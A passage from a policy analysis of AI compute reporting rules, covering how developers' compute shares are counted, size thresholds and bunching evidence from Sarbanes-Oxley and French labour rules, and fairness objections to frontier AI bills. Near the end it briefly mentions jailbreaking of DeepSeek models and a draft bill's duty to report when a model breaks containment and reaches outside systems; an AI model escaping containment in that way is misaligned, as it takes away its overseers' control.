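Some of the uncertainty is about which compute to count as a company's own. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Anthropic pays for that compute and books all the revenue, so Epoch AI includes it in Anthropic's total. Under its arrangement with Microsoft before 2026, OpenAI didn't pay for the compute and booked only 20% of the revenue, so Epoch AI leaves it out of OpenAI's. This choice may change the estimates by around 10% to 25%. It would also change the reported share of compute that goes to each use. For example, if a developer has 500,000 H100-equivalents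 for research, 400,000 for its own customers and 100,000 at a cloud partner, its research share is 50% if it counts the partner's chips and 56% if it doesn't. A reporting rule should treat both arrangements alike, preferably by listing partner-run compute on a separate line.

### What compute shares leave out

A company can devote a smaller share of its compute to capabilities and still do more capabilities research than before. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total compute grew from 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million a year later. If the share for capabilities had fallen from 66% to 20% in that year, the amount would still have risen from about 138,000 to 238,000 H100-equivalents. Reports need to give absolute amounts as well as percentages, and anyone designing a cap has to decide whether to limit the amount or the percentage.

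Better methods also let researchers achieve more with the same compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should compare perplexity, which would capture some of this improvement. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. On OpenAI's main test data, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since fallen below 0.8.

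In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, considers perplexity a much better guide for pacing than compute alone, because so much of the progress comes from using compute more efficiently. Zvi also points out that perplexity measures only pre-training, and that scores depend on the test data and on how each model divides text into tokens, which makes companies hard to compare. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and could do far more. Perplexity would therefore be a useful addition to a compute report but a poor substitute for one.

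Neither measure shows whether people or AI systems are doing the research. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The framework is closer to Anthropic's automation index than to Anthropic's compute figures. A laboratory where people design every experiment could spend 80% of its compute on capabilities, while one where AI agents do nearly everything could spend 30%. The first would look more worrying than the second under VCAD, but less worrying under ARI's framework.

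The two kinds of report can share their records. Dean and Larsen's log links each research job to the agent that started it, so a company that kept the log could calculate how much of its research compute went to jobs started by AI agents. That figure would be easier to audit than another AI model's ratings of 15,000 tasks, but less informative, because starting a job is only a small part of research. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic believes any frontier developer could reproduce Anthropic's index with its own data and have a third party validate the result. The companies would first have to agree on what counts as a task, or they could raise or lower the result by dividing their work differently.

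### Small laboratories, cloud companies and open-weight developers

Dean and Larsen's categories suit a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, which does research and sells access to its own models. They fit other companies less well, which could make a harmless firm look reckless.

A small laboratory with no customers yet might rent 1,000 H100s and use 95% of them to train its first model. Its capabilities share would be far higher than that of a company with 1.7 million H100-equivalents and a share of 50%, but it would be using only 950 chips for capabilities, compared with the equivalent of 850,000 H100s at the large company. The laboratory's figures would also fluctuate, because it might use most of its chips for a training run for six weeks and none for training over the next six. A three-month average would describe its compute use better than a report every two weeks.

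A small laboratory would also need a simpler log. If small laboratories have to file at all, which is a separate question of fairness, a cloud bill and a list of projects would cover most of what the regulator needs. If a laboratory has five projects, one person can classify everything in an afternoon, and the auditor can read all of it instead of a sample.

A cloud company, by contrast, controls a great deal of compute whose purpose it doesn't know. Google has said about half of its machine learning compute in 2025 went to its cloud business, which includes both its own Gemini models and chips it rents to others. Epoch AI thinks Google DeepMind's share of Google's total could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Rented chips need their own category, in which the cloud company reports the hours and the customer reports what it used them for. The regulator could then compare the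 two filings. If Google reported renting 300,000 H100-equivalents to Anthropic and Anthropic reported renting 200,000 from Google, one of them would have to explain the difference.

Large technology companies also use AI chips in their older businesses. Meta trains large models to recommend posts and advertisements, and analysts estimated in mid-2025 that this took 50% to 60% of its chips. This work doesn't count as serving customers under Dean and Larsen's definition, which covers access through programming interfaces, websites and apps. Counting it as capabilities R&D would greatly exaggerate Meta's frontier research, but omitting it would leave a large share of the company's compute unchecked. The report should therefore have a separate line for other AI products, with the same logging and auditor.

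An open-weight developer may use almost no compute to serve customers, however popular its model becomes, because other people run the model on their own machines. Suppose two developers each use 100,000 H100-equivalents for capabilities research, and each model needs another 100,000 to answer its users. The developer that hosts its own model would report that 50% of its compute goes to capabilities research, and the open-weight developer would report 100%. A 60% cap on that share would restrict only the open-weight developer, although both do the same amount of research. A cap on the absolute amount of research compute would treat them alike.

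Even complete reports from every leading laboratory would cover only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operational supply at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced American developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest belongs to cloud companies and their other customers, so a report's line for rented chips may eventually matter as much as the one for capabilities.

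## What size-based reporting rules did in finance and employment

Finance and employment rules have used size thresholds for much longer than AI rules have. American securities law has exempted small companies from some filings since the 1930s, and French employers take on many additional duties when they reach 50 employees. Economists have studied both cases closely because they can compare similar firms on either side of a threshold.

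### Fixed costs and the height of the line

Lawmakers usually exempt small firms because a fixed cost takes up a larger share of their revenue. A $2 million report costs 0.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 20% for one with $10 million.

Real costs are less extreme, because a bigger company takes longer to audit. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reproduces official figures on audit fees in 2004, the first year in which American companies had to report on their internal controls. Among companies that filed these reports, the median fee was 1.14% of revenue for those with a market value of up to $75 million, about nine times the 0.13% for those above $1 billion. The ratio had been about the same in 2003, when the medians were 0.64% and 0.07%. The new requirement nearly doubled fees as a share of revenue for both groups.

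A fixed reporting cost also determines which firms will limit their sales to stay below a threshold. Suppose that firms make ten cents of profit on every dollar of sales, and that the $2 million report is required once annual revenue reaches $500 million. A firm that could sell $510 million would make $51 million, or $49 million after paying for the report. It would make almost $50 million by staying just below $500 million, so it will limit its sales. The two choices are equal for a firm that could sell $520 million, and a firm that could sell more will cross the threshold.

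If the line were at $10 million instead, a firm that stopped there would make a profit of $1 million, and it would gain nothing by growing until it could sell more than $30 million. The same report would hold back firms that could grow by up to 4% at the higher line, and firms that could grow to as much as triple their size at the lower one. A high line therefore hinders growth much less than a low one, though it may have other faults.

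An economist who didn't know the cost of the report could estimate it from firms' behaviour, which is the idea behind bunching analysis. If firms cluster just below $500 million and hardly any have revenue between $500 million and $520 million, the firm at the top of the gap must have been willing to give up $20 million of sales, or $2 million of profit, to avoid crossing the threshold. Real gaps are never empty, since firms differ and don't fully control their size. Economists therefore fit a smooth curve to the numbers of firms well away from the threshold, extend it across the threshold, and count how many more firms are just below it than the curve predicts.

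The method assumes the curve would have been smooth without the rule. It also measures only the net cost to whoever runs the firm. If a duty benefited firms more than it cost them, for example by winning investors' trust, they would bunch just above the line.

### Internal-control reports and the $75 million line

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate, and an outside auditor to give an opinion on them. Starting in 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applied both requirements to companies with a public float (the market value of shares not held by insiders) of at least $75 million. The SEC repeatedly postponed both requirements for smaller companies. Their managers have had to make the assessment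 since 2007, but Congress permanently exempted these companies from the requirement for an auditor's opinion in 2010.

Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the delay to isolate the section's effects. He collected the public float of 301 companies by hand and compared those just above the line in 2004 with those just below. Some companies might have shrunk on purpose to stay below the line, so he used their float in 2002, before anyone knew where the line would be, to predict which side they would be on. Companies that had to comply reported their earnings more conservatively, as Congress had intended. Compliance was also costly, and on balance it reduced the market value of small firms. An early version of the study found that audit fees doubled in the first year for companies that had to comply.

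That first year was unusually expensive, because auditors who understood the new rules were scarce and the official guidance arrived late. In 2007 the auditors' regulator issued a new standard, apparently to make the work cheaper. The result also applies only to companies near $75 million, and a fall in share prices doesn't reflect benefits to anyone except shareholders.

The delay gave companies a reason to stay small. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, studied 6,946 annual observations of companies worth up to $150 million. They measured the difference between exempt and covered companies from June 2003 to the end of 2005, then compared it with the difference between similar groups from 1999 to 2001, before the act. The covered companies were a useful comparison because they had little to gain from falling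 back below $75 million. For most of the period, they could leave the system only if both their float and their revenue stayed below $25 million for two years.

After the act, exempt companies were 8.5 percentage points more likely to be below the line a year later than the comparison would predict. Some of the ways they stayed below it had lasting effects. Exempt companies with a float above $45 million, which were closest to crossing, cut investment by 3.3% of their assets relative to smaller exempt companies. They were also more likely to pay cash to shareholders, and they reduced the number of shares in outsiders' hands by about 4%.

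Other methods were temporary. The SEC measured a company's float once a year, on the last business day of its second quarter. In that quarter, the proportion of bad news in exempt companies' announcements was 29 percentage points higher than expected from the comparison. These companies were also less likely to report a rise in earnings, and their earnings rebounded more than usual in the following quarter.

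The evidence on announcements is thin because it comes from only 175 company-quarters. The covered companies were also much larger, with a median float of $91 million compared with $25 million for the others, and they had to pay for compliance, so part of the difference between the groups may come from the act's effect on the covered companies. Gao and colleagues also can't tell whether managers stayed below the threshold to save their shareholders money or to avoid scrutiny of themselves.

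Dharmapala (2016), in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*, applied bunching analysis to a far larger set of about 161,000 annual filings from 1993 to 2015. Before the act, the number of filings showed no unusual pattern around $75 million. Afterwards, the range from $66 million to $75 million contained 257 more filings than the 1,334 that the smooth curve predicted. The curve predicts about 148 filings per $1 million of float, so the excess equals the number normally expected in a range about $1.7 million wide. Dharmapala therefore estimates that companies near the line reduced their float by $1.7 million on average. With further assumptions, he puts the net cost of crossing the line at $4 million to $6 million, spread over the years a company could expect to stay below it.

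Companies bunched most heavily between $69 million and $71 million instead of just under the threshold, probably because they can't control their share price on the day their size is measured. The estimate has two main weaknesses. Crossing the threshold also brought earlier filing deadlines and, from 2008, fuller general disclosure, so section 404 may not explain all of the bunching. And there were fewer missing companies above the threshold than extra ones below it, until Dharmapala used the years before the act to estimate the expected distribution.

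Studies that Dharmapala reviews suggest which companies stayed below the threshold and how. In a sample of 257 companies, Nondorf, Singer and You found that those with powerful chief executives and weak monitoring were more likely to stay below it. If that is right, the companies that most need an audit are also more likely to stay exempt from it. Dharmapala's own result held even when he left out the companies with the most entrenched managers. In a later study of 716 companies, Gao found that those likely to face higher compliance costs classed more of their shares as belonging to insiders. This lowered their float without any change in the business.

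It is harder to say how much misreporting the exemption allowed, because no auditor gives an opinion on exempt companies' controls, and that opinion would be the most direct evidence. Ge, Koester and McVay, whose work Dharmapala also cites, instead used a prediction model to estimate the probability that these companies misreport the state of their controls. On the act as a whole, Coates and Srinivasan (2014) conclude in *SOX after Ten Years* that the quality of financial reporting seems to have improved, but that the research showing the act caused this is weak and its net effect on society is unknown.

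### Fifty employees in France

A French firm that reaches 50 employees has to set up a works council with its own budget, form a health and safety committee, and share profits with staff. It also has to send the government a detailed report on its employment contracts every month. In tax records, far more firms have 49 employees than 50.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used this pattern to estimate the cost of the duties, with tax data on roughly 200,000 manufacturing firms from 1995 to 2007. Firm sizes normally follow a power law, in which the number of firms falls by a constant proportion each time size doubles. If firms paid only a one-off cost on reaching 50 employees, they would cluster just below 50 and leave a gap above it, but beyond the gap the numbers would return to the usual curve. A cost for every employee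 would also make all larger firms smaller, which would shift the curve down beyond the gap. They found such a shift and calculated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

They then used an economic model to estimate the effect on the French economy. Productive firms stay too small, and the demand for labour falls. If wages could fall freely, the loss would be 1.3% of GDP. With wages as inflexible as they are in France, some people lose their jobs instead, and the loss is 3.4%. Workers lose most, while small firms gain because they can hire more cheaply and are exempt from the duties.

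These totals depend heavily on the model, as other estimates from the same kind of data show.

| Estimate | Cost of being above the line | Loss to the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Garicano and colleagues, earlier draft | Not compared here | Under 1% of GDP with flexible wages, over 5% with rigid ones |
| Garicano and colleagues, 2016 | 2.3% tax on labour | 1.3% of GDP with flexible wages, 3.4% with partly inflexible ones |
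| Gourio and Roys | About one year's salary, once, plus a 0.04% payroll tax | Slightly under 0.3% of output per worker, or about a tenth of that if new firms can enter easily |

The first row comes from Garicano and colleagues, who were then using data from 2002 to 2007. The last comes from *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, in which Gourio and Roys fitted their model to the break in firm sizes at 50 employees. For a firm with exactly 50 employees on equal pay, a 2.3% tax costs more than one salary a year, while a 0.04% tax costs a fiftieth of a salary. The higher estimate relies on the downward shift among all larger firms, which could have causes other than the duties at 50.

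Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) made a more basic correction in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*. The headcount in the tax data is the number the employer enters on a form. Employers also file a payroll record for each employee, which is much harder to falsify because payroll software generates it and errors bring heavy fines. When Askenazy and colleagues recalculated each firm's headcount from the payroll records, using the tax form's definition, the spike at 49 disappeared.

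The share of firms that declared fewer employees than their payroll showed jumped from about 50% to 70% at the 50-employee threshold. Firms at or just above the threshold disproportionately declared exactly 49 employees, leaving out one if they had 50, two if they had 51, and so on, which careless counting wouldn't explain.

Under-reporting also helped firms avoid works councils. About 60% of firms that declared 50 or more employees had a works council the following year, compared with about 25% of those that declared just under 50. When Askenazy and colleagues sorted the same firms by actual workforce, the share with a works council barely jumped at 50. The headcount on the tax form had no legal bearing on works councils, but it was often the only public figure, so unions and employees relied on it. The firms that under-reported kept growing about as fast as the others.

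A longer paper by Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (2022), concludes that the duties may cost the economy less than studies that assume perfect compliance have found, but it doesn't offer a replacement figure. Its payroll count of full-time equivalents omits temporary workers, and some works councils may be missing from the official records. Garicano and colleagues had also tried the payroll data and reported that their results changed little, because their estimate depends more on the downward shift than on the spike.

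There is also some sign that firms really did hold back hiring. Pakes (2011), in *Firm Size Distortions and Productivity*, points out that hours per employee rise just before 50, as they would if firms gave existing staff more work instead of hiring. But they would also appear to rise if firms reported hours accurately and understated their headcount. The evidence on works councils is hard to explain except by under-reporting, so it seems safest to treat the spike at 49 as mostly under-reporting and the 3.4% figure as far too uncertain to use in designing other rules.

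### Ways to soften the jump

**Tiered duties** reduce the profit firms give up to stay below a line. In the earlier example, firms that could sell between $500 million and $520 million hold back to avoid a single $2 million report, and they give up an average of $1 million of profit each. If the law instead adds $500,000 of duties at each of four revenue levels, only firms that could sell up to $5 million above a level hold back. If firms are spread evenly, the same number hold back in total, but they give up an average of $250,000. Section 404 ended up with a version of this system, in which managers at every listed company make the cheaper assessment and only companies above the line pay for the auditor's opinion.

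Measuring over a longer period makes temporary manipulation less useful. A company that pushes its share price down by 5% on the SEC's test day lowers its measured float by 5%. If the SEC used the average over the year's 250 or so trading days, the same one-day fall would lower it by 0.02%. Averaging over several years also protects a company from taking on permanent duties after one exceptional year, but it doesn't stop a company from deliberately staying below the threshold every year.

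France's 2019 PACTE law counts a threshold as crossed only after five consecutive years above it, according to France Stratégie (2025), although separate counting rules apply to works councils. With a threshold of 50 employees, the count would restart for a firm that had 55 employees for four years and 49 in the fifth. A rule based on the five-year average would have covered that firm, because its average is almost 54.

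Long periods are also risky when firms grow quickly. If an AI developer's revenue goes from $50 million to $200 million to $900 million, its three-year average is $383 million, below California's threshold for a large developer. Compute also grows quickly. If it increased fourfold each year, a developer that first crossed a compute threshold in year one would be training with 256 times as much by year five as in year one, and a rule like the French one would still not apply to it.

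**Grace periods** give a company time to prepare after it crosses a threshold. For most of the period from 2002 to 2015, French rules applied only after a firm had exceeded 50 employees in at least 12 of the previous 36 months, and the firm then had another 12 months to comply. The SEC's delays were less helpful because companies couldn't tell when the delays would end. Gao and colleagues suggest that some companies stayed below $75 million partly because they hoped for a permanent exemption, which Congress eventually gave them. A grace period should therefore have a fixed length that starts when the company crosses the threshold, like the 90 days in the FRONTIER Act.

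**A separate exit threshold**, set below the entry threshold, stops companies from moving in and out of a rule whenever their size fluctuates. Under a rule that the SEC issued in December 2005, a company whose public float had crossed $75 million remained covered until its float fell below $50 million. This keeps the series of reports unbroken, but it also gives companies more reason to avoid crossing the entry threshold, because they would have to report for longer. California's SB 53 may have the strongest form of this problem, because a company that has once trained a model above 10^26 operations seems to remain a frontier developer indefinitely.

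All these methods make a rule more complicated, which can make compliance harder to check. In France, calculating the legal headcount required the details of every employment contract, which neither the staff nor outside unions could see. A rule with a simple measure and a visible jump in obligations may produce better compliance than a smooth one that only the company can calculate.

### What carries over to AI

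The cost estimates don't carry over to AI. Dharmapala could recognise 257 extra filings because he knew to expect 1,334. The United States has only a handful of frontier developers, so one company just below a threshold could be there by chance, and a bunching analysis would reveal nothing. But a regulator with so few companies can ask each one why it stopped where it did and compare the answer with the company's training plans.

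Avoidance is also weaker evidence about whether an AI rule is worthwhile. Share prices and bunching measure a rule's cost minus what the company or its owners gain. That is a reasonable start for internal controls, because the audit mainly protects investors, but AI reports mostly protect outsiders. If a report cost a developer $5 million, earned it $1 million in customers' trust, and prevented $20 million of expected harm to the public, the developer would pay up to $4 million to avoid the rule, even though the rule would leave society $16 million better off.

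The case for exempting small firms is also weaker for AI. Outside shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so exempting a company with a float below $75 million puts less than $75 million of their money at risk. A company's size therefore indicates both what it can afford and roughly how much its investors could lose. An AI developer's revenue indicates only what it can afford, because a laboratory with $10 million in sales could release a model that does damage worth many times the whole company. The fixed cost of reporting still justifies giving that laboratory a cheaper form or help with the cost, but not exempting it. Whether it must report has to depend on a test of the model.

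The finding that firms adjust whatever the law measures also applies to compute, which is easier to adjust than float or headcount. A developer sets the amount for each training run and can control it almost exactly, so it wouldn't need the buffer of several million dollars that listed companies left themselves. To stay under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 could stop 5% early and lose very little capability, while one planning 5 × 10^26 would have to give up 80% of the run. Any bunching should therefore come from developers whose plans are already close to the threshold, though whether they would bother is disputed.

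The French evidence on declared numbers applies most directly because AI developers calculate the compute totals they declare, as French employers did with the headcount on their tax forms. Many of those employers declared 49. The payroll records that revealed the underreporting already existed for another purpose, and employers had good reasons to keep those records accurate. Cloud bills and chip purchase records are the nearest equivalent for compute. A regulator that routinely compared these records with developers' declarations, especially those just under a threshold, would be doing what Askenazy and colleagues recommended to the French government.

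## Fairness objections to rules that bind only some developers

Even a developer that counts its compute honestly may resent having to report it when a competitor just below the threshold doesn't have to. Officials, executives and campaigners have made versions of this complaint about most AI laws and bills with thresholds. Some critics, though, object to having a rule at all, and moving the threshold wouldn't satisfy them.

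### Objections to any rule

David Sacks, the White House's AI czar until March 2026, has made both kinds of objection. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for an antitrust waiver or a government approval process. He argued that market pressure and product liability, which lets people sue over defective products, already discipline AI companies. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes remarks from August in which he called a proposed federal testing body "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He said that models would wait in line for tests and China would win.

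A pure reporting rule creates no such queue, because a company can release its model once it has filed the report. Liability is a more serious alternative, but it deters rich companies more than poor ones. A company worth $400 million that causes $5 billion of damage can pay for at most 8% of it, while a company worth a trillion dollars would have to pay for all of it. Injured people also need evidence of what went wrong, and test reports could supply some. Constantin points out that the EU will apply strict product liability to standalone software from 9 December. The EU has also kept its reporting duties, so a government can use both.

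Others reject regulation more broadly. According to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" in September and opposed new rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang took the risks more seriously, but argued that companies would pace themselves safely without regulation.

Developers can be treated unequally even without a statute. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic withdrew them from all its users to avoid breaking the restriction, and didn't restore access until 1 July. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* gives this as an example of the uncertainty that companies face without a clear legal framework. With a published threshold, Anthropic would at least have known in advance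 whether the rule applied to it, and the rule would also have applied to rivals with similar models.

### Start-ups and the 10^25 threshold

Sacks objects that unequal coverage would hurt start-ups. In October, when Anthropic's draft federal bill was circulating in Congress, he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies". He thought the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he argued on 30 November that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^25 would also catch much weaker ones and give large laboratories an advantage over smaller rivals, because they could more easily afford to comply.

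He is right about the compute figure on its own. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which many start-ups could raise. Kumar and Manning also expect the number of models above that compute threshold to more than triple between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028.

But compute is only one of the conditions in the June framework on which Anthropic based the bill. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* limits the rules to companies that also earn more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. To meet the spending condition, a start-up would have to spend about seventy times the cost of that $14 million run. If a start-up with $60 million in AI revenue doubled that revenue every year, it would meet the revenue condition in the fourth year, at $960 million.

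*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, attributes these dollar conditions to the framework but doesn't specify whether the draft bill repeats them. Sacks's objection would be largely correct if the bill left them out. If it kept them, established software firms would have the most reason to complain, because "AI-related revenue" could include sales of any product with an AI feature. A company that sells $600 million of accounting software with a built-in assistant, and trains a $14 million model of its own, would meet both conditions despite being far from the frontier. More companies like this would meet them as chips got cheaper, which fits Sacks's word "eventually".

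Congress could fix this by counting only revenue from selling access to models, or by raising the compute threshold to 10^26. The European Commission has applied duties above 10^25 FLOP since August 2025 with no condition on the company, so it could test his prediction directly by publishing how many small firms have had to notify it.

### Small models with dangerous skills

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones. Raising the threshold would strengthen that objection. He also complained that the bill ignored where people used a system, so it would apply strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions.

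Later models have partly proved him right. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 at mathematics and coding within months of o1's release. They think o3-mini probably took less than 10^26 operations to train. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, note that DeepSeek's latest models at the time also fell below California's threshold. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found these models far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

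Weak safeguards don't give a model dangerous skills, though. A model that obeys every request but knows little virology can't do much to help someone build a biological weapon. The DeepSeek tests show that training compute is a poor guide to safeguards, but they are weaker evidence that models below the threshold are as dangerous as those above it.

A good reply to Newsom, for general-purpose models, is that a small model often gets a skill some time after a larger one, as o3-mini did, so reports on the largest models give the government some warning. They don't give the same warning about a specialised model trained on, say, DNA sequences, because it can gain a skill that no larger general model has had. Executive Order 14110 had a separate, much lower threshold for such models, but California and New York have none. In its comments on the draft California report, LawAI called compute an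 excellent initial filter, best combined with capability tests, tiers, exemptions and multiple definitions. A separate definition for biological models would answer Newsom's objection better than a lower threshold for every model.

The law could also address Newsom's second complaint by regulating uses of AI instead of models. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a business advertising a job on social media might have needed one, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A rule like this treats AI companies and their customers more alike, but it requires paperwork from thousands of firms that can't tell whether a developer trained a model badly.

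### Rules that large companies help to write

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was using regulation to benefit itself at the expense of start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so his sector also has an interest in the outcome.

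A year later, critics who want stricter regulation made almost the opposite charge. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it was likely to soon cause a disaster that killed or badly hurt more than 50 people or did more than $1 billion in damage. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that this would leave out smaller disasters and harms such as fraud, and that the bill could stop states from passing stronger laws. Ketan Ramakrishnan, Ball's co-author on the entity-based regulation paper, called the bill "astonishingly bad". Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi concludes that Anthropic's policy team seems to have put business interests ahead of safety.

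Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement that Zvi reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft's risk threshold came directly from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider the number. He argued that the power to halt a model needs a meaningful legal standard to guard against abuse. He also promised to clarify which powers states would keep.

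Zvi replies that the Hugging Face attack "would not trigger anything" without the required deaths or damage. This is a strong point about the power to block models but weaker about reporting, because Cimino says the draft requires companies to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI took a position between them. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes him calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought it was much weaker on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, but saw a possible reason other than profit. Those were the powers that a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse. Anthropic had cause to worry about such abuse because the Pentagon had blacklisted it earlier in the year.

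Anthropic's proposals fit the second charge better than the first, at least if the draft bill keeps the dollar conditions of the June framework. Those conditions exempt everyone with less than $500 million in AI revenue and $1 billion in research spending, so a company trying to burden start-ups would hardly have suggested them. The proposed high bar for government action and single federal agency might well appeal to a company trying to limit its own exposure, although it might have honest reasons for supporting both. Letting companies choose and pay their evaluators is another weakness, because a company could pick a lenient one. Cimino said Anthropic was still considering how to prevent this "evaluator shopping".

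Companies can also gain from laws that require only what they already do. CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Suppose a large developer already spends $3 million a year on safety reports. A law requiring them costs it nothing extra, but a rival that publishes nothing would have to spend $3 million a year to comply. If the reports are useful to the public, the law can still be justified, since the rival had been saving money by leaving the public uninformed. But any requirement that matches one company's existing format deserves a close look.

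Like Anthropic, OpenAI has proposed rules. It published a blueprint for a federal framework in June that would codify recent and pending state laws, according to Khan (2026) in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Large developers know more about training and testing than legislators do, so excluding them from drafting would produce worse rules. Legislators could instead require each company to publish its proposal, with an estimate of which companies it would cover and what it would cost each of them. Anthropic showed its draft to a few congressional offices, and the public learned of it from the press.

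### Similar companies on opposite sides of the line

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that SB 53 creates a regulatory cliff, which could lead companies to stay just below 10^26 FLOP or structure their business to stay below $500 million in revenue. It also describes the compute threshold as several orders of magnitude above current training runs, in which case no company would be close enough to need to avoid it. But Singer and Phillips-Robins had reported in October 2025 that outside analysts thought a few models, including some from OpenAI and xAI, were already above the threshold.

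The compute cliff is a concern for developers whose plans are already near the threshold, but the revenue cliff matters less in a fast-growing industry. If the extra duties cost $5 million a year and a company makes ten cents of profit on each dollar of sales, it gains by limiting its sales only if its revenue would otherwise be between $500 million and $550 million. A company that doubles its revenue every year passes through that range in about seven weeks. It also can't easily avoid the threshold by splitting up, because California adds the revenue of affiliates.

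A company that earns $501 million may still ask why it faces stricter rules than one that earns $499 million. American courts demand little justification for such differences between businesses. Under rational-basis review, a law survives if there is any conceivable legitimate reason for the distinction, and the challenger has to rule out every such reason. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that exempted some television operators from needing a local franchise, depending on whether the buildings they served had a common owner. The Court held that legislatures need no evidence for such a distinction, and that any line will leave some nearly identical cases on opposite sides.

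The company with $501 million in revenue would almost certainly lose a challenge to the threshold. California could argue that companies with more revenue can better afford a safety framework, even if the legislature never gave that reason. A challenger would have a better chance if it could show that legislators chose the threshold to punish one unpopular company, because hostility alone is not a legitimate reason.

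Courts can be stricter when a law affects speech, and a duty to publish reports compels companies to speak. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink, partly because an exemption for the first $100,000 of supplies left only a handful of large publishers paying it. Courts review required disclosures of plain commercial facts more leniently than taxes on the press, so a state would find it easier to defend requiring a company to report its compute total than requiring it to publish its opinions about catastrophic risk.

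EU law is stricter, because its principle of equal treatment requires lawmakers to treat comparable situations alike unless they can justify the difference objectively. In the *Arcelor* case of 2008, a steelmaker complained that the EU's emissions trading scheme covered steel but left out chemicals and aluminium. The Court of Justice agreed that the industries were comparable, but upheld the scheme because the chemical industry had so many plants that including them would have made the scheme hard to run at first, and because non-ferrous metals such as aluminium emitted only about a tenth as much carbon dioxide as steel. The court let the legislature proceed in stages, as long as it used objective criteria based on the technical information available.

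A threshold that starts with the few developers using the most compute would probably pass this test, but it would be harder to defend if nobody had reviewed it for years, because the technical information would have changed.

EU measures must also be proportionate, meaning suitable for their aim and no more burdensome than necessary. Suppose the Commission required a small provider to pay for a full set of biological tests after a cheap test had shown that its model lacked the relevant knowledge. The provider could argue that stopping after the cheap test would protect the public just as well. But when lawmakers make complex technical choices, the Court of Justice usually intervenes only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate. Both legal systems would therefore allow many thresholds that are hard to defend as fair, and a legislature should explain the threshold it chooses even where no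 court would require it to.

### Foreign and open-weight developers

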